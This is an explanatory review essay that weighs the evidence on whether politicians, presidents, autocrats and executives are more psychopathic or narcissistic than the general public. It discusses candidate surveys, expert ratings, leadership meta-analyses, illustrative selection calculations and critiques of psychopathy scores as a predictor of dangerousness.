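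The response rate is good for a survey of politicians, and those who took part resembled the rest in most respects. However, sitting members of parliament took part less often, as did candidates of two right-of-centre parties, the CDU and the AfD. Candidates further to the right scored higher, which is one reason Maier and colleagues think the average they found may be too low. Most of the sample had never held a seat, and 38% stood for parties too small to be in parliament. Winners did not score higher than losers, nor incumbents higher than challengers. So even if the gap with students were real, the study provides no evidence that higher-scoring candidates are more likely to end up governing. The candidates' age, sex, ideology and electoral record together explained only 4.9% of the variation in their scores, so one can infer very little about a candidate's character from his or her party.

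A Danish survey points the opposite way. *House of Cards or West Wing?* (Schumacher and Zettler, 2019) measured honesty-humility, a trait that combines sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. Low honesty-humility overlaps substantially with what the dark-triad traits have in common, and in the German survey honesty-humility correlated at −0.42 with the six-item scale. The 239 Danish parliamentary candidates reported much higher honesty-humility than a community sample. They also described themselves as more agreeable, conscientious and open than ordinary citizens. The candidates may have these virtues, but people whose careers depend on their reputations would also give such answers if they were untrue. The link with ideology also reversed, with right-wing politicians in Denmark reporting more honesty-humility.

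Maier and colleagues call for a survey that asks a representative sample of Germans the same six questions, which would settle much of this. Their later work has addressed other questions. They retested 106 Berlin candidates when the city repeated its 2021 election in 2023, and found that scores were stable. A 2025 paper on negative campaigning covers 2,328 candidates in 12 state elections. In Britain, Silvester and colleagues gave the Mach-IV to 231 elected local politicians, and those with higher scores reported more political manoeuvring. This finding compares councillors with each other, so it doesn't show whether they are more Machiavellian than their voters.

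### Who wants to run for office

Surveys of the public avoid some of these problems because would-be politicians and everyone else answer the same questions. In 2017 Julie Blais and Scott Pruysers found that Canadian students with more narcissistic and Machiavellian traits had more interest in standing for office, which political scientists call nascent ambition. Rolfe Peterson and Carl Palmer later reported similar results from the United States. The results for psychopathy are less consistent. But students are far from holding office, and most people who consider politics never enter it.

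In 2022, van de Wardt, Bundi and colleagues surveyed 11,610 people in nationally representative samples from Canada, Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands and Switzerland for *Too honest and humble to run for office?* (2025). People lower in honesty-humility were more likely to have thought about running, to consider themselves qualified, to report that someone had asked them to run, and to have actually run. No other trait in the six-trait model was consistently linked to all four.

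The result for feeling qualified is partly circular, because modesty is a component of honesty-humility and immodest people will rate their own qualifications higher. The result for having run for office is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on how people judge themselves. But it doesn't show whether recruiters prefer people low in honesty-humility, whether those people put themselves forward more, or whether they accept more of the invitations they get. The survey also measured personality after people had run, and campaigning might itself make a person less modest.

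Danish candidates seem more honest than the public in one study, but Denmark is also included in the five-country survey that links candidacy to lower honesty-humility. Parties or voters may filter out less honest aspirants before they reach a national ballot. Candidates answering as politicians may also flatter themselves more than citizens in a general survey do. The five-country survey is the better evidence about people who seek office, because it asked both groups the same questions and covered different electoral systems. But in a sample of this size, even a correlation of 0.02 would be statistically significant, so consistent results don't imply a large difference. The link also doesn't show how many candidates are extreme. American research has also linked empathy to political ambition.

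### Presidents, as experts rate them

Steven Rubenzer and Thomas Faschingbauer asked biographers and other experts to rate 42 American presidents, from George Washington to George W. Bush, on a long questionnaire about the Big Five traits. Other researchers then combined the answers into estimates of darker traits, much as Sanz-García and colleagues did with their Spanish volunteers.

*Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency* (Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues, 2012) estimated two components of psychopathy in U.S. presidents. Fearless dominance is the boldness component of Lilienfeld's questionnaire, and impulsive antisociality covers recklessness and disregard for rules. The study compared these estimates with historians' verdicts on each presidency and with objective events. Emory University (2012) reported that Theodore Roosevelt ranked highest on fearless dominance, followed by John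 F. Kennedy.

| Estimated trait | Outcome | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| Fearless dominance | Overall performance | 6.41 |
| Fearless dominance | Crisis management | 7.72 |
| Fearless dominance | Public persuasiveness | 11.29 |
| Impulsive antisociality | Impeachment resolutions in Congress | 15.16 |
| Impulsive antisociality | Negative character | 119.99 |

The higher the χ² value, the less likely chance is as an explanation. For a single trait, a value above 3.84 would normally occur by chance less than once in 20 tests. χ² doesn't measure how strong a relation is, and the usual way of converting it into a correlation doesn't work here. Dividing 119.99 by the 42 presidents and taking the square root gives 1.69, but a correlation can't exceed 1. This is probably because the analysis used ratings from several experts for each president. The table therefore supports a link between boldness and a good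 reputation but doesn't show how strong the link is.

Watts, Smith and Miller (2013), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Grandiose Narcissism*, used the same ratings to estimate presidents' grandiose narcissism, the self-assured and domineering kind. They found that presidents were more narcissistic than the general population, and increasingly so over time. More narcissistic presidents had better ratings for greatness, persuasion and crisis handling (χ² between 4.70 and 7.37 for these and related outcomes), and were more likely to win the popular vote. They were also more likely to face impeachment resolutions and to behave unethically.

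That comparison comes closest to a direct answer about presidents, and it is plausible, since a modest person is unlikely to seek the job. But experts know presidents from speeches, letters and the memories of people who had reasons to admire or resent them, and nobody has asked biographers to rate ordinary people from comparable material. The rise over time may also reflect changes in campaigning, since nineteenth-century candidates often left the speeches to their supporters, while modern ones have to promote themselves on television for months.

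The ratings are also subject to hindsight. The experts knew how each presidency had ended when they rated the president's character, and someone who knows that a president handled a crisis well will tend to remember him as calm. Richard Nixon's raters, for example, knew about Watergate. The personality scores therefore partly reflect the outcomes, and a correlation between the two partly shows that historians are consistent. Using objective outcomes such as election results doesn't solve this, because the raters knew those too.

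The same problem affects Harden's research on narcissism and war, which covers 19 presidents since 1897 and reuses the Rubenzer and Faschingbauer ratings. The three presidents rated most narcissistic (Roosevelt, Lyndon Johnson and Nixon) started about half of the international disputes in the study. Their narcissism may have led them into conflicts, or biographers may have described them as domineering because of those conflicts. Because these three men account for so much of the pattern, rating one of them differently could change it noticeably.

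### Is boldness part of psychopathy?

In the Scientific American interview *Seeking a Chief Exec with the Right Stuff?*, Lilienfeld described fearless dominance as a subset of the traits that are part of psychopathy. That would mean some successful presidents had a psychopathic trait that served them well, but if his critics are right that fearless dominance isn't part of psychopathy, the study found only that historians admire calm, confident leaders.

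Lilienfeld and others who consider boldness part of psychopathy start from Cleckley, who described psychopaths as charming and free of nervousness. They argue that without boldness, psychopathy is hard to tell apart from antisocial personality disorder, which describes many anxious and hot-tempered offenders. Boldness would also explain why a psychopath can look so normal. Christopher Patrick and his colleagues treat it as one of three components of psychopathy, along with meanness and poor self-control. An alternative model in the current psychiatric manual similarly describes a psychopathic variant of antisocial personality disorder marked by a lack of anxiety and a bold manner.

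In 2012, Joshua Miller and Donald Lynam made the main case against counting fearless dominance as part of psychopathy, after pooling studies that had used Lilienfeld's questionnaire. People with high fearless dominance tended to be well adjusted, with little anxiety or depression, and the trait was only weakly linked to antisocial behaviour and to other measures of psychopathy. It makes little sense to call a trait a symptom when it mostly predicts good health. In Big Five terms, fearless dominance is largely extraversion plus emotional stability, which psychologists can measure without mentioning psychopathy.

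Defenders answer that a feature that is harmless by itself may be dangerous in combination with others. A callous person who is also fearless, for example, might do more damage than one who worries about getting caught. Critics say that studies looking for such a combined effect have mostly failed to find it. The two sides have still worked together on the study of presidential narcissism, which Miller co-authored.

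Counting boldness as part of psychopathy affects scores a good deal. Suppose a questionnaire gives equal weight to two unrelated components, boldness and a combination of callousness, deceit and impulsiveness. Someone 2 standard deviations above average in boldness and average in the other component gets a total about 1.4 standard deviations above average (2 divided by √2). That puts them in the top 8% for "psychopathy", even though only their boldness is unusual. A profession full of such people, whether politicians or firefighters, would appear unusually psychopathic.

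However psychopathy is defined, the presidential results are a reason to report the components separately, because impulsive antisociality had almost none of the favourable associations that boldness had. Saying that good presidents are "more psychopathic" hides this difference, and boldness alone doesn't show whether a leader cares about other people.

### Autocrats, candidates and partisan raters

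Alessandro Nai's international survey asks scholars who know a country's politics to rate its leading candidates on a shortened Dirty Dozen. *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) used these ratings to compare 14 leaders with autocratic tendencies, including Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump, Viktor Orbán and Benjamin Netanyahu, with 143 other leaders. More than 1,800 scholars rated candidates in 81 elections between 2016 and 2019. The 14 scored higher than the others on all three dark traits and lower on agreeableness and emotional stability.

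The researchers, quoted by the University of Amsterdam (2020), say that the autocrats' average profile differs "consistently – and often substantially" from that of the others. In a simple comparison of 14 autocrats with 143 others, a difference has to exceed about 0.55 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the significant gaps are probably at least moderate. Individual autocrats vary, however, and Putin stood out for relatively high strategic planning, which fits the textbook Machiavellian better than the impulsive psychopath.

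The comparison is also somewhat circular. A scholar who believes that a leader jails opponents and lies to voters will agree that he manipulates people and lacks remorse, because both describe the same conduct. And since every leader in the sample is a politician, the study can't show whether politicians in general differ from the public. Studies that start from notorious cases can't show this either. Coolidge and Segal, for example, profiled Adolf Hitler, Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-il, and all three predictably had very high ratings for sadistic and narcissistic disorder.

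Outside raters tend to score politicians much higher on dark traits than politicians score themselves. In a 2022 study by Nai, outside raters gave 49 top candidates from 22 countries an average of 2.6 on a 0-to-4 scale, equivalent to 3.6 on the 1-to-5 scale of the German survey. The German candidates' self-ratings averaged 2.50, more than a full point lower. National leaders may well be higher in these traits than state-level candidates, but the two studies also used different questionnaire items, and people usually describe themselves less harshly than their critics do.

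Such ratings are not diagnoses, and political loyalty affects them, though how much depends on the question. Fiala and colleagues asked 219 American voters to rate Trump on a personality disorder questionnaire. Clinton voters placed him in the 99th percentile for both narcissistic and sadistic traits. Trump's own voters placed him in the 94th and 98th, so partisanship can't explain most of that result. But when Nai and Maier used the Dirty Dozen, strong Democrats gave him an average of 6.50 for Machiavellianism and strong Republicans only 3.80. In a 2025 paper by Prusik, 456 voters generally rated Trump higher than Joe Biden on the dark tetrad, and their ratings again varied by party.

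Scholars have political opinions too, and most know a leader only through the media. Smith and colleagues point out that some studies found moderate to high agreement between raters. Such agreement rules out careless guessing, but raters who have all watched the same news footage can agree and still be wrong. The studies also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because 15 of the 40 in the review draw on either Nai's survey or the presidential ratings.

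### Speeches in the Senate

Leanne ten Brinke and her colleagues tried to avoid relying on reputations by studying behaviour. For *Virtues, Vices, and Political Influence in the U.S. Senate* (2016), they collected 502 video clips of 151 American senators speaking on the Senate floor between 1989 and 1998, one for each senator in each two-year Congress. According to Pacific Standard's *Virtue, Vice, and the U.S. Senate*, assistants looked for virtues such as courage and humility, and vices such as emotional detachment, a lack of empathy and pleasure in others' misfortune. Senators who showed more virtue gained influence after they took on leadership roles, while those who showed signs of psychopathy gained none or lost some.

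This method's advantage is that the coders judged what they saw, but they saw very little. The Varsity's *Virtues could they be the key to political influence* (2016) reports that they watched only the first minute of each clip. A floor speech is a performance, often scripted by an assistant, and a senator reading out a dull amendment may look emotionally detached for reasons unrelated to psychopathy. Using several clips of the same person reduces this error, but most senators had five or fewer.

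Like the index of chief executives' narcissism, the scores only rank senators against one another, so they can't show whether senators are colder than other people. Counting pronouns has the same weakness. Yang and colleagues found that four American presidents used "I" and similar words more than five Australian prime ministers did, and took this as a sign of narcissism. But a president answers for the executive branch, and so has more occasion to say "I" than a prime minister who speaks for a cabinet.

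### Why Washington, D.C. ranks first

In 2018 the economist Ryan Murphy ranked the American states and the District of Columbia by psychopathy. He did not assess anyone for psychopathy, but used a formula to combine existing average scores on the Big Five personality traits for each place. High extraversion and low neuroticism, the ingredients of boldness, raised a place's score, as did low agreeableness and low conscientiousness. The District of Columbia scored far higher than any state, which Murphy noted fits the idea that psychopaths do well in politics.

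The ranking also compares a city with whole states. Washington has no farmland or small towns to balance its urban population, so New York City or San Francisco would be a fairer comparison than New York State or California. Washington's residents are also unusually young and well educated, and many moved there for demanding careers.

Above all, politicians are a tiny share of Washington's population. The city has about 700,000 residents, while Congress has 535 voting members, many of whom keep their main home in the state they represent. Even if all 535 lived in Washington, had taken the questionnaire and scored 3 standard deviations above the average, they would raise the city's average by only about 0.002 standard deviations. The city's score therefore can't be used to tell whether members of Congress are high or low in these traits.

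## Do these traits help people gain and keep power?

People in power could score higher than everyone else on psychopathy or narcissism for four reasons. People with these traits may want power more, others may choose them for it more often, they may keep it longer, or holding power may make people more psychopathic or narcissistic. A survey of serving executives or politicians can't distinguish between these explanations, because it measures people only after they have gained power. The cause matters because screening candidates would help keep callous people out of office if ambition or selection explains the higher scores, but not if people become callous once they have power.

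Psychologists also separate leadership emergence from leadership effectiveness. *Differential Behavioral Pathways Linking Personality to Leadership Emergence and Effectiveness in Groups* defines emergence as becoming influential in a group and taking the leading role, and effectiveness as guiding the group well in that role. A trait can help with one and not the other.

### Wanting power

The evidence on ambition is strongest for narcissism. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* (Kennedy, Chan and colleagues, 2021) cites Badura and colleagues' meta-analysis of 100 studies, which divided the motivation to lead into three parts. Narcissism correlated at 0.51 with enjoying leadership and thinking of oneself as a leader, at 0.31 with seeing leadership as a duty, and at −0.17 with being willing to lead without personal benefit.

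A correlation of 0.51 has large effects. If only the keenest tenth of the population seek a leading role, and narcissism and keenness to lead both follow a bell curve, about 11% of that tenth would score at least 2 standard deviations above average in narcissism, compared with 2.3% of everyone. But the correlation is partly circular, because people score points on the NPI, the most popular narcissism questionnaire, for liking authority and considering themselves good leaders.

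Kennedy and colleagues also asked 750 university students in Singapore whether they planned to become managers or leaders. This intention correlated at 0.19 with total dark-triad scores. Narcissism still predicted it after the researchers controlled for extraversion, so the link wasn't only due to narcissistic students being more outgoing. Students with higher dark-triad scores were also less willing to lead without personal benefit (−0.35), and this willingness was almost unrelated to planning a career in leadership (0.06). Employers who wait for selfless people to apply may therefore get few more of them than if they picked candidates at random. But the students were 23 on average, and many people that age don't carry out their career plans.

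There is much less evidence that psychopathic people are especially ambitious. *Leader emergence and affective empathy* (2020) studied 96 people and found that those with a stronger desire for power for their own ends emerged as leaders more often (a correlation of 0.25). Psychopathy had no detectable relation to that desire (−0.09), and people with higher psychopathy scores emerged as leaders less often (−0.25). In the surveys of political ambition, narcissism predicts an interest in running for office more consistently than psychopathy does.

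### Being chosen

*Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) pooled 18 samples with 3,131 people to test whether groups pick narcissists as leaders. In most of the studies, students discussed a task in a group with no appointed leader, and then they or observers rated who had led. The average correlation between narcissism and emerging as a leader was 0.12.

Questionnaires and ratings both contain random error, which makes a correlation look weaker than it is. Researchers correct for this by dividing by the square root of the two measures' reliabilities, which run from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). With typical values of 0.87 for the NPI and 0.61 for ratings by peers, the correction is

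0.12 / √(0.87 × 0.61) ≈ 0.16

which is also the corrected average that Grijalva and colleagues report. Even after this correction, narcissism accounts for less than 3% of the variation in who emerges as a leader.

The advantage seems to fade as people get to know each other. The corrected correlation was 0.18 when raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known the person longer, but the second figure comes from only five samples and the difference could be due to chance. An older study by Delroy Paulhus, in which groups met repeatedly over several weeks, shows how this may happen. Members described the narcissists as confident and entertaining after the first meeting, but as hostile, arrogant and cold by the end. Colleagues on a small team will usually get to know a narcissist this well, but voters and boards that hire from outside may never do so.

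Extraversion appears to explain why groups pick narcissists. It correlates at 0.55 with narcissism and at 0.33 with emergence. The effect that narcissism has on its own, when extraversion is held constant, is

(0.16 − 0.33 × 0.55) / (1 − 0.55²) ≈ −0.03

This is practically zero, so groups choose outgoing people and get some narcissists along with them. A selection panel could use this finding by learning to discount talkativeness. But the leaders groups choose are no less narcissistic for it, so the full correlation of 0.16 is still the right one for estimating how many narcissists reach the top.

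Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) pooled 92 samples on psychopathy and leadership in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* They found that psychopathy had a weak positive correlation with becoming a leader and a weak negative one with being effective as a leader. The first is usually quoted as 0.07, which corresponds to about half of one per cent of the variation. According to Kennedy and colleagues, the positive result holds for rank, speed of promotion and number of leadership positions held, but the correlation with peers' ratings of leadership potential was slightly negative and not statistically significant. Psychopathic people may be better at impressing those who decide promotions than those who work beside them. Some may also have exaggerated their rank in studies that relied on self-reports.

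Not every study finds even this small advantage. In a 2016 study, Daniel Spurk and his colleagues surveyed 793 German employees early in their careers. Narcissism correlated with a higher salary and Machiavellianism with holding a leadership position, but psychopathy correlated with worse results on every measure of career success. Studies will often conflict when the true correlation is as small as 0.07. A study needs about 1,600 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small, and most leadership studies have far fewer.

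In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms report that men with psychopathic tendencies were more likely to become leaders, whereas women with these tendencies were less likely to get good ratings as leaders. They call this a double standard, and Iowa State University (2018) presented it under the heading "Men get away with it". But these are different outcomes, and a double standard would be clearest in a comparison of men and women on the same one. Women may also need to be more exceptional than men to become leaders in some companies, in which case the women in these samples would differ from the men in other ways.

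### Disagreeable people, 14 years later

Most of this research measures personality and leadership at the same time. *People with disagreeable personalities* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020) instead followed people from university into their careers. Disagreeableness, the low end of agreeableness in the Big Five, covers the coldness, deceit and selfishness that the dark traits share.

In the first of the two studies, 457 graduates of American universities had filled in a personality questionnaire as students between 1999 and 2008. In 2018, about 14 years later on average, they reported how much influence they had at work, how much they controlled subordinates, and how high they stood in the hierarchy. Extraversion predicted power, with a standardised coefficient of 0.25 (comparable to a correlation), but disagreeableness did not (0.045, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.04 to 0.14).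 The second study covered another 214 graduates and added ratings by 540 of their colleagues. In that study, the coefficient for disagreeableness was 0.020 (−0.12 to 0.15). The result was the same for men and women, and in cut-throat and friendly organisations.

The colleagues' ratings suggest why nastiness didn't pay.

| Behaviour at work | Correlation with power | Correlation with disagreeableness 14 years earlier |
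|---|---|---|
| Dominant and aggressive | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Political, such as building alliances | 0.49 | −0.09 |
| Generous and caring | 0.36 | −0.23 |
| Competent | 0.45 | −0.11 |

Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which was associated with having more power, but they were also less generous, which was associated with having less. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Intimidation was the weakest of the four routes to power, and disagreeable people had no advantage in the other three. However, the data on behaviour and power come from the same year, so some people may have become generous or aggressive because they already had power.

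Anderson and colleagues conclude that nasty people "reach the top just as often as nice" ones. That goes further than their data, because the participants were about 38 on average and few can have been at the top of a large organisation. The two studies rule out a large advantage, but they are consistent with the small positive correlation for psychopathy (0.07), which lies inside both confidence intervals. A study of 457 people would detect a true correlation of that size only about one time in three.

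Psychopathy may also help a little, even though disagreeableness does not, because many psychopathy questionnaires include boldness, which overlaps with extraversion. If boldness produces the correlation of 0.07, callousness may have no effect on who gets promoted. Promotion would then raise the number of powerful people with high psychopathy scores more than the number who are cold and ruthless.

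### Staying in place

Hardly any studies track how long people with dark traits keep their positions, and Anderson and colleagues list this as an open question. Researchers have studied how well such people perform, though, and performance should affect whether they stay.

| Who rated the leader's effectiveness | Samples | Corrected correlation with narcissism |
|---|---|---|
| The leader | 11 | 0.29 |
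| Subordinates | 10 | 0.12 |
| Superiors | 19 | 0.04 |
| Colleagues of equal rank | 8 | 0.02 |

Across all 32 samples that used other people's ratings or an objective measure of leaders' effectiveness, Grijalva and colleagues found a corrected correlation of 0.03 between narcissism and effectiveness. Narcissistic leaders consider themselves good at their jobs, but their superiors and peers see them as about average. So employers have little reason to remove someone for being narcissistic, and a board that relies on a chief executive's own account may overrate a narcissist.

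If leaders' effectiveness rises with narcissism up to a point and then falls, the rise and fall can cancel out when researchers fit a straight line, leaving an average effect near zero. To look for such a curve, researchers add the square of the narcissism score to the equation and check whether its coefficient is negative. Grijalva and colleagues found this pattern, with leaders in the middle range doing best. Landay and Harms suggest that something similar may hold for psychopathy, because a leader with none of its boldness may avoid hard decisions. The upper end of the curve is harder to establish because few people score that high. Anderson and colleagues looked for a curve in who gains power, rather than in how well people lead, and found none, though in their first study the coefficient was negative and not far from significance (−0.054, with an interval of −0.12 to 0.01).

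The evidence on psychopathy and job performance is less favourable. O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior*, pooled 245 samples with 43,907 people and found that employees higher in psychopathy or Machiavellianism did somewhat poorer work. A newer meta-analysis of 166 samples, covered in PsyPost's *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (January 2026), found that people with more psychopathic traits performed worse at their tasks, helped less beyond their duties, and did more to harm the organisation or their colleagues. These studies mostly concern employees in general. PsyPost's *Teams led by powerful but psychopathic leaders perform worse, study finds* (2023) describes a German study of 281 leaders by the psychologist Iris Kranefeld, in which psychopathic leaders' teams did worse if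 the leaders had a lot of power.

Psychopathic leaders should lose their posts somewhat sooner than others if organisations remove leaders for bad results, but a powerful leader can blame subordinates, dismiss critics or leave for a better job before the results come in. Among Babiak's management trainees, the high scorers got poor appraisals from their bosses but held ranks similar to everyone else's. In politics, staying in power also depends on whether anyone can remove the leader, and an autocrat who jails his rivals can govern badly for decades.

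### Being changed by office

Anderson and colleagues suggest that power may cause some powerful people's nasty behaviour. If so, bosses could be more callous than other people even if callousness didn't help them get promoted.

Their own data give little support to the idea that power makes people disagreeable, at least in ordinary careers. When they measured personality again in 2018, some participants had gained much more power than others, but disagreeableness and power were still unrelated. However, the participants described their own personalities and may have missed a change that their subordinates would have noticed. Middle managers also have bosses, so the result is weak evidence about people whom nobody can dismiss.

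Researchers could run a better test on politicians by measuring candidates before an election and again some years later, then comparing narrow winners with narrow losers, who should have been much alike beforehand. The retest of Berlin candidates found stable scores, but it was small and spanned less than two years. Experiments that give people power over others can separate cause from effect more clearly, but only for short periods and with small stakes.

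### What a weak correlation does at the top

A correlation of 0.07 sounds negligible, but selection for top positions is severe enough to make it matter. Suppose that a single combination of talent, effort, luck and connections decides who reaches the top 1%, and that both this combination and psychopathy follow a bell curve. The top 1% of a bell curve score 2.67 standard deviations above average, on average. If psychopathy correlates at r with the combination, then

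average psychopathy of the top 1% = 2.67 × r standard deviations above the population average

With r = 0.07, the top 1% score on average 0.19 standard deviations higher in psychopathy than everyone else. A cut-off that 1.2% of the population reach is 2.26 standard deviations above the population's average but only 2.07 above the top group's, so 1.9% of the top group reach it. A group of 1,000 leaders would then include about 19 psychopaths instead of 12.

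The table repeats the calculation for three estimates of psychopathy in the general population: the strict average from community interviews (0.27%), the pooled figure for the PCL-R family (1.2%) and the pooled figure for every instrument (4.5%). Three rows use the correlations for disagreeableness and narcissism instead, to show what would happen if psychopathy helped as much as those traits do.

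| Correlation with reaching the top | Source | 0.27% becomes | 1.2% becomes | 4.5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | Disagreeableness, Anderson's first study | 0.4% | 1.6% | 5.8% |
| 0.07 | Psychopathy, Landay and colleagues | 0.5% | 1.9% | 6.6% |
| 0.12 | Narcissism, uncorrected | 0.7% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| 0.16 | Narcissism, corrected | 0.9% | 3.4% | 10.2% |

The starting rate affects the result more than the correlation does. The resulting rate roughly doubles from the top of a column to the bottom, but grows more than tenfold from the first column to the last.

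Several of the assumptions are doubtful. Psychopathy scores have a longer tail than a bell curve, which weakens the effect. If the tail thinned out at a constant rate (an exponential distribution), the same shift of 0.19 standard deviations would raise the share from 1.2% to only 1.4%. If very high scorers are too reckless to be promoted, the effect would be smaller still.

The imperfect measurement of psychopathy by questionnaires has the opposite effect. If questionnaire scores correlated at 0.6 with the real trait, and their errors were unrelated to leadership, a measured correlation of 0.07 would correspond to a true one of about 0.12, and the rate of 1.2% would rise to 2.6%. The largest uncertainty may be whether the correlations apply to the most powerful people at all. They come mainly from students, employees and managers, and nobody has measured them for the chief executives of large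 companies or for heads of government.

### Repeated selection and unstable politics

People rarely reach the top in one step. A future prime minister may have to win a nomination, a seat, a ministry and a party leadership. Personality stays much the same and affects every contest, while luck changes each time, so several mild contests favour a trait more than one severe contest does. The next table assumes a starting rate of 1.2%, a correlation of 0.07, and one winner for every ten competitors in each round.

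| Competitors for each top place | One severe contest | Successive rounds of one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9% | 2.2% (2 rounds) |
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 3.9% (4 rounds) |
| 1,000,000 | 2.8% | 6.4% (6 rounds) |

The right-hand column probably exaggerates the advantage. The studies behind the 0.07 measured people's rank and the number of posts they had held, which already reflect several rounds of promotion, so applying the figure again at each round counts some of the advantage twice. Colleagues also get to know a person better over time, which seems to make narcissists less appealing and may do the same for psychopaths. People who keep moving to new organisations, or who appeal directly to voters, could avoid this loss of appeal.

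Political turmoil could strengthen the correlation between these traits and success in each round of selection, as well as add more rounds. Willingness to betray allies and kill rivals may be an advantage in a civil war or a purge, even though it is useless in an ordinary company. Nobody has measured the correlation in such conditions, but one round at a correlation of 0.3 would shift the average level of these traits among those selected about as far as four rounds at 0.07.

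Some laboratory evidence suggests that insecurity helps people with dark traits gain power. In three experiments with 141, 238 and 602 participants, *Leadership and the dark triad of personality* found that people high in these traits reacted to doubts about themselves with more hostility, which increased their motivation to lead. In three further small studies, with 58, 87 and 189 participants, people who felt unsure of who they were gave more support to leaders with psychopathic traits. However, uncertainty about oneself differs from the insecurity of living through a coup.

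Ruthlessness can hurt a leader even in politics. Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that his findings aren't directly about elections, but that disagreeable politicians might struggle to keep the alliances they need. An autocrat also needs his generals and police chiefs to trust his promises. Alliances may matter more while a leader is rising than after he controls the army, so he could be careful with his allies for years and then turn on them.

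### Which claims about elites fit the correlations

The measured correlations are compatible with a psychopathy rate among leaders of up to about twice the general rate. The 3.9% rate among Babiak's trainees is harder to explain. If the general rate is 1.2%, the trainees' average psychopathy score would have to be about 0.5 standard deviations above the general average. That requires a correlation of about 0.19 if the trainees were the top 1% of the workforce, or 0.28 if they were roughly the top tenth, which is more likely. A general rate of 0.27% is a fairer starting point because, like the 3.9%, it counts only people above the strict cut-offs. With that rate, the correlation would have to be about 0.38 even if the trainees were the top 1%.

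The distribution of the trainees' scores also doesn't fit this kind of selection. A trait that helps people advance should raise the group's average, but the trainees scored slightly lower on average than the community sample, with a few people far above the rest. Promotion that mildly favours psychopathy doesn't produce this pattern, but a biased sample or a harsh rater could. The low end of the study's margin of error, about 2%, would fit the correlations if the rate in the general population were 1.2%.

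If we again assume that 1.2% of the general population are psychopaths, the claim that 21% of executives are would require a correlation above 0.5 between psychopathy and success. That is much higher than the 0.33 for extraversion, the strongest predictor of leadership emergence in this research. If the 21% came from a looser cut-off that 6.7% of ordinary people would also have exceeded, a correlation of about 0.27 would be enough, but that is still almost four times the figure for psychopathy.

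Claims that leaders are unusually narcissistic are more plausible. If the correlation between narcissism and success is 0.16, the most successful 1% would be 0.43 standard deviations more narcissistic than other people, and 5.8% of them would score at least 2 standard deviations above the general average, compared with 2.3% of everyone. Narcissists' greater wish to lead could raise these figures further, especially for offices that people must campaign for. The experts' judgement that American presidents are more narcissistic than the public is therefore quite believable, even though the method behind it is weak. But most leaders would still fall well short of 2 standard deviations above average. The correlation would have to be about 0.75 for people that narcissistic to make up half of the top 1%.

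## Do trait scores show how a person would use unchecked power?

Trait scores are useful for deciding whom to trust with power only if high scorers would do more harm with it than low scorers. Nobody has tested this directly, because researchers can't give unchecked power to a random sample of people. They have instead studied whether the scores predict violence, misconduct at work, and selfishness in games played for money. Almost everyone in these studies either risked punishment or had only a few dollars to gain.

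### What psychopathy scores predict

In *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo reviewed 33 meta-analyses and pooled 17 results from ten of them, covering about 77,000 people. Their definition of dangerousness included reoffending, prison misconduct, bullying, and aggression that people admitted to or showed in a laboratory. Dangerousness correlated at 0.28 with psychopathy (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.34), so the two share about 8% of their variance. The researchers rated most of the 33 meta-analyses as low in quality, but dropping the three weakest results barely changed the correlation.

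This correlation is respectable for the field. Gillespie and colleagues compare it with 0.20 to 0.30 for a person's criminal history and 0.30 to 0.40 for risk-assessment tools. It is still a weak basis for judging one person. Suppose that psychopathy and dangerousness both follow a bell curve, and that "highly psychopathic" and "highly dangerous" each describe the 2.3% of people who score at least 2 standard deviations above average. Only about one in 12 highly psychopathic people would also be highly dangerous. That is nearly four times the rate in the general population, so a high score is a warning sign. But 11 in 12 highly dangerous people would score below the psychopathy cut-off.

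Questionnaires predicted dangerousness better than interviews did (0.34 against 0.21), but this doesn't show that questionnaires are the better instrument. Many of the questionnaire studies also relied on people's own reports of their aggression, and someone who is frank about their traits will tend to be frank about their aggression. The outcomes also differed. Two of the six interview results were for sexual reoffending, which the PCL-R predicts badly (0.07 and 0.14), and the other four ranged from 0.24 to 0.31.

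The pooled figure also doesn't show a difference between the two halves of the checklist. Gillespie and colleagues couldn't pool the results for each half because too few studies reported them separately, but they list the results of a 2003 meta-analysis by Glenn Walters that pooled each half separately.

| Outcome | Interpersonal-affective half | Lifestyle-antisocial half |
|---|---|---|
| Any reoffending | 0.15 | 0.32 |
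| Violent reoffending | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Violent offences in prison | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Most of the checklist's predictive power comes from its lifestyle-antisocial half, which includes the items on past offending, so the checklist is largely predicting crime from past crime. A candidate for high office usually has no criminal record. That leaves the interpersonal-affective half to assess, which shares only 1% to 3% of its variance with these outcomes.

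Cold people can still do harm. Police and prison records mostly capture crimes that somebody noticed, so they over-represent impulsive offenders. A 2019 meta-analysis by Sleep and colleagues used questionnaires instead, and found that aggression correlated at 0.48 with meanness, 0.45 with poor self-control and 0.12 with boldness. Another, by Cardinale and Marsh, found that callous and unemotional traits were more closely linked to planned aggression (0.41) than to angry reactions (0.30). These figures are probably too high because people reported on both the traits and the aggression. Still, they suggest that callousness matters most for planned harm, which is the kind least likely to lead to an arrest.

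### The case against the diagnosis

In 2020, Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths reviewed the evidence for the common beliefs that people with high checklist scores are dangerous, are untreatable and have no conscience. They concluded that the research does not support these beliefs. In his book *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), Larsen goes further and argues that the diagnosis has failed as science and does harm in courts and prisons.

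Sceptics' main argument against using psychopathy scores to judge dangerousness is that the reasoning is circular. If raters give points for a long criminal record, a high score will predict more crime even if there is no such thing as a psychopathic personality. The label would then add no information to the record, but it can still influence a judge or a parole board by making them picture a serial killer.

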